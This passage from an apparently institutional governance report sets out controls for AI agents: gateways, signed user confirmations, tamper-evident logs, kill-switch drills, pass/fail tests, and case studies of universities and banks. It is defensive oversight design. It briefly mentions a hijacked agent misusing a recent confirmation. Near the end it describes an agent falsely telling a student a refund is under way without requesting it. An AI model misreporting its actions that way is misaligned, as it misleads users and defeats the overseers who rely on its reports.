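| 7. The student confirms the amount and account | Refund application | A person has seen the details of the payment | None | About 2 minutes |
| 8. The agent asks for a token to pay | Authorisation server | The finance office lets this agent pay refunds, and the token covers only this one | 0.05 s | None |
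| 9. The agent requests the payment | Tool gateway and decision point | Kill switch, amount, payee, balance left to refund, daily total, hours | 0.1 s | None |
| 10. The money goes out | Finance system | No earlier payment has the same reference | 0.01 s | 0.5 s |
| 11. The gateway records the result | Central log | The entry contains the finance system's reply, not the model's account | 0.01 s | None |

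The log has the decision from step 9 at 10:02:14 and the result half a second later, both under run refund-7f3a.

Excluding the student's two minutes, the refund takes 9.6 seconds, of which the checks take 0.4 seconds. Most of the checking time is spent on network traffic and writing to the log, and very little on evaluating rules.

Kodathala's gateway ties each tool call to a recent message from the user. The user's software signs every message, along with the time and a single-use number. The agent must attach the identifier of the latest verified message to each tool call, and that identifier soon expires. At the university, the payment request in step 9 would carry the identifier of the student's confirmation in step 7. A hijacked agent couldn't make payments in the student's name an hour after the student had left. It could still misuse a recent confirmation, so the gateway should also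 compare the amount and account with what the student saw.

The log can fail halfway through a refund too. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends that the basic record (the time, tool, operation and outcome) still be written when the software that adds further detail fails. The gateway could hold a payment if it can't write the basic record, but let the payment go ahead if only the hash of an attachment is missing.

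### A drill at 2 a.m.

The refund agent can't pay refunds at night, so it can't lose refund money if it gets stuck in a loop at 2 a.m. But version 7 of its policy doesn't limit when it can send emails or how many it can send. A drill can expose this gap before a student receives hundreds of messages.

A tester sends a marked request from a test student's account at 02:00. A script takes the model's place and requests the £140 payment, which the gateway refuses because of the hour. The script then emails the student to say the refund is in progress, and repeats both steps every five seconds. The tester has switched off the automatic stop for single runs, because such a stop can fail, as OpenAI's did in September.

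| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | The gateway refuses the first payment, and the first email goes out |
| 02:00:45 | The tenth identical refusal triggers an alert to the technician on call |
| 02:09:00 | The technician reads the alert at home and halts the refund agent from a phone |
| Within seconds | Both gateways refuse the agent's requests, the sign-in service revokes its tokens, and the platform saves the agent's state and ends the process |
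| 08:00 | A clerk takes over the request, and the agent's owner starts a review |

The university already has a technician on call at night for the public admissions chatbot, with a target of 15 minutes from alarm to stop. The technician doesn't need to understand refunds, because the alert identifies the run and the action that keeps failing. The stop has to cover the model gateway as well as the tool gateway. If it covered only the tool gateway, the agent would do no further harm to students but would keep running up model costs.

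By 02:09 the agent has sent 108 emails and spent £2.16, at 2p per model call. If nobody had acted before 08:00, it would have sent 4,320 emails and spent about £86. The payment rule would then have allowed its requests, and the £140 would have gone out once.

After a real incident, the clerk would apologise to the student and deal with the refund. The owner would have to fix the policy, for example by limiting the agent to three emails per run. A step limit would help with unforeseen loops. Hemingway's hard-stop experiment stops the agent after 50 steps even if no operator intervenes. If the university's gateway had allowed only 50 tool calls per run, this loop would have ended after about two minutes and 25 emails. The owner and a second person approve the restart once the new policy has passed a test.

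The log should contain 108 refused payments, 108 emails, the alert, the technician's name, the time of the stop and any requests refused afterwards. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which covers agents that control laboratory instruments, likewise recommends recording any operator override along with the caller, tool, arguments and result.

The tester then compares the log with two independent records. The finance system should show no payment, and the mail server should show 108 emails. A count of 111 would mean three emails had bypassed the gateway or the log had lost them. Once the auditor has received the 03:00 hash, nobody can remove these entries without detection. The log can prove what the agent requested and who stopped it, but with a real model it wouldn't show why the model kept trying.

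### Pass-or-fail tests

Each item of the minimum needs a test that it can clearly fail.

| Control | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Look up the owner of every credential the platform has issued | Every owner still works at the university and confirms owning the agent |
| Identity | Revoke the refund agent's credential during a run, without using the kill switch, and time its last successful action | Nothing succeeds more than 5 minutes after the revocation |
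| Access | Request a £240 refund and an undefined action through every gateway, then try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine | Every attempt fails, and the log contains each request that reached a gateway |
| Spending limit | In a test copy, request refunds until the total reaches £3,000 | The next request fails and an operator receives an alert |
| Protection of the log | Try to add, change and delete an entry with the agent's credential, then alter an entry in a test copy | The three attempts fail, and an alarm reports the altered entry within a day |
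| Content of the log | Pick ten payments and reconstruct who authorised them | An investigator succeeds with all ten within an hour |
| Agent stop | Press the switch during a run that has a sub-agent and a queued payment | No request that arrives after the press succeeds, and the queued payment stays put |
| Platform stop | Halt everything during a maintenance window | All 40 applications are in their safe state within 15 minutes, and the emergency account still works |

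To test the log's content, the tester should pick the ten payments from the finance system, because payments picked from the log can't reveal gaps in it. Even then, if the log lacked one payment in ten, a sample of ten would miss the problem about 35% of the time, so the university also needs the automatic daily comparison of totals.

More than one party can authorise an agent's action. For the £140 refund, the student confirmed the payment, the finance office wrote the policy that allowed it, and the agent's owner put the agent into service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assigning accountability to such roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single decisive person afterwards. It also calls for logs of every hand-over between agents and identifiers that distinguish copies of the same agent.

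Someone outside the platform team should run the tests, and no more agents should get permission to pay, send or delete while any test is failing. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose own log verifier once checked nothing, distinguish controls that are "built" from controls that are "wired", meaning connected to the running system. A project plan usually records only that a control has been built.

### Institutions that already run a shared platform

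The Dutch pilot at Fontys ICT is the closest published case to the example university. It ran for six months with 300 users, who signed in with their institutional accounts. A user's group determined which models that user could see, and people lost access as soon as they left. Projects that needed direct access to models received keys with their own spending limits and never held the supplier's key. The gateway recorded usage and cost but not the content of conversations.

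Each person approved for direct access received $10, and only one project asked for more. The chat interface had a monthly limit of $500, or about $1.67 per user, and spending never reached it. Huijts and Suilen report reliable operation and no privacy incidents. They built the platform themselves, and their checks on suppliers' policy changes were informal, so they could have missed an incident. The pilot mainly gave people access to models and did not let agents change the institution's records. It therefore provides good evidence that sign-in and spending limits are feasible at this scale, but little evidence about kill switches.

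**BNY** has gone much further with agents that act. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reports that each digital employee can be a bundle of agents with its own login and email address. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) counted 134 in February, working alongside about 48,100 people. Microsoft, which supplies cloud services to the bank, puts the number at nearly 140. Each has an employee number and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output, and a new agent goes through a 16-step approval process.

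BNY's first agent for payments has a narrow scope. It reads the address on a cross-border payment, works out which country a place name such as "York" refers to, checks the country code and submits the correction to a person for review. Microsoft reports that the check now takes under 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Fast Company (2025) adds that the bank separates its agents' data access by team, and that a human manager must approve any software patch an agent writes.

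These results come from the bank and a company that sells to it, not from an outside audit. The accounts give no error rates or times from drills, so they can't show how well the controls work. One login for a bundle of agents may be too coarse for an investigator unless the log identifies each agent in the bundle.

A 16-step process may suit 140 agents, but some banks have thousands. Forrester reports that over a third of BNY's employees have built a custom agent, which would be more than 16,000 people. PYMNTS's *UBS Employees Run 12,700 AI Agents as Bank Automation Accelerates* (2026) reports that employees at the Swiss bank use more than 12,700 personal agents. Nobody can keep a register of that size by hand, so the platform has to add each agent when an employee creates it.

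The US General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other federal agencies, launched USAi in August 2025. GSA (2025) calls it the government's first shared platform for experimenting with AI models. It gives agencies a common chatbot and a programming interface for automated uses. MeriTalk reports that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and that GSA planned to add 60 by the end of the year. These numbers don't measure safety. According to FedTech (2025), agencies can apply their own guardrails or rely on those of the vendors, so two agencies on the same platform may have quite different protection.

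**Other universities.** EDUCAUSE's *Beyond AI Adoption* describes TECgpt, a platform on which teachers at Tec de Monterrey in Mexico build AI agents without programming. EDUCAUSE's *Building an Institutional AI Platform from the Inside* (2026) presents Aurora, which a small data team at a midsized institution connected to its existing campus systems. Its design includes human approval. Both sources are conference presentations by the platforms' builders, but Aurora suggests that an institution without a large engineering department could do this work.

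### What existing products supply

The university doesn't have to build most of the components itself. Microsoft's *Govern Azure platform services (PaaS) for AI* lists settings that Azure customers can switch on, and these cover part of every item in the minimal set.

| Item | Setting in Microsoft's products | What the university adds |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Entra Agent ID lists agents made with two of Microsoft's own tools, Foundry and Copilot Studio | Agents made elsewhere, and an owner who accepts the job |
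| Identity | Managed identities let software sign in without a stored password | The link between the agent and the student it acts for |
| Access | Roles, network limits and a list of approved models | Rules about amounts and payees |
| Spending | Quotas and limits on the amount of text that models process | Limits on refunds |
| Log | Monitoring, threat detection and alerts | A copy of the hashes outside the university |
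| Stop | The gateway can slow traffic or cut off an endpoint | A single switch for each agent, and drills |

The spending row is the easiest to misread. A limit on model use might cap the refund agent's bill at £5 a day, but a single model call can lead to a £200 refund. The product doesn't come with the university's refund rules, so the finance office has to write them.

Microsoft also recommends temporary administrator rights, which a person requests for a particular job and which then expire. These would suit the few people who can edit the refund policy or the gateway's settings.

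### What to demand in contracts

Suppliers' public documents are most detailed about controls that also help to sell their products. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 16 kinds of safeguard. Coverage was strong for agent identity, tests of capabilities and defensive security products. It was weaker for obligations to shut agents down in an emergency, remedies for people who suffer harm, and public disclosure of incidents. Simons and colleagues stress that a missing statement doesn't prove a missing safeguard, and they studied only one company. But a customer can't enforce a safeguard that the supplier hasn't promised, so the university should ask for these terms in writing:

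- a way to suspend the agent at any hour, with a maximum delay and a yearly test
- logs that the university can export, which name the agent and the user and state the period they cover
- notice before the supplier changes the model or adds an agent to an existing product, with the new feature off until the university turns it on
- a report within 72 hours of any incident that affects the university's data
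- a contribution to the cost of repairing harm that the agent causes.

If the supplier of the library catalogue refuses some of these terms, the university can decline the agent and keep the catalogue.

### A small organisation that buys all its AI

A charity with 12 employees might use an assistant in its office software, an invoice agent in its accounting product and a chatbot on its website. It has no gateway and nobody to run one, so its minimal set of controls is software settings, a few sheets of paper and a calendar reminder.

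1. **Register.** The charity writes one page for each product. Koch and Wellbrock's "agent charter" is a good model, with the agent's purpose, users, data, permitted and forbidden actions, owner, measures of success and shutdown procedure.
2. **Identity.** Employees sign in to all three products through the office software's sign-in service. The invoice agent gets its own user account in the accounting product if the supplier allows it.
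3. **Access.** The assistant may only draft, and the chatbot sees only public pages. The invoice agent prepares payments but has no access to the bank, where a person releases each one.
4. **Log.** The owner downloads each product's activity record every month and stores it where the product can't reach it.
5. **Stop.** Each charter says where to switch the product off and whom to telephone. To stop everything, the director disables the sign-in accounts, takes the chatbot off the website and calls the suppliers.

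Removing the agent's access to the bank replaces most of the refund agent's policy. Koch and Wellbrock's invoice agent may not change supplier records or release payments above a threshold. The ban on changing records matters for the charity too, because an employee who releases a payment may not notice that the supplier's bank account has changed.

The tests also become simpler. Once a quarter, an employee switches off each product, checks from another account that it has stopped, and traces three invoices from the bank statement back to the person who approved them. With three products, this might take a morning. A charity this small probably can't negotiate its contracts, so it should check that a product has an off switch and an exportable log before buying it.

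### What remains out of reach

Neither organisation can control AI that people use through private accounts. LearnWise, a company that sells AI to universities, cites an EDUCAUSE survey of 1,960 people who work in higher education. Of these, 94% had used AI tools for work in the previous six months, but only 54% knew of their institution's AI policies. The test of the university's register covers only credentials that the platform has issued, so the register could pass while many staff used tools it does not list.

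An institution also can't see most of a supplier's internal systems. The charity can export the invoice agent's activity record, but it has to trust that the supplier recorded everything. The university can at least compare a supplier's log with its own records when the agent writes to a university system.

The platform also can't detect when an agent falsely claims to have taken an action. Kodathala's gateway doesn't cover a model inventing a tool's result without calling the tool. The refund agent could tell a student that the £140 is on its way without ever having requested the payment. No request would reach the tool gateway, so the gateway would have nothing to refuse or record. The refund application can reduce this risk by showing the payment's status directly from the finance system, next to the model's message.
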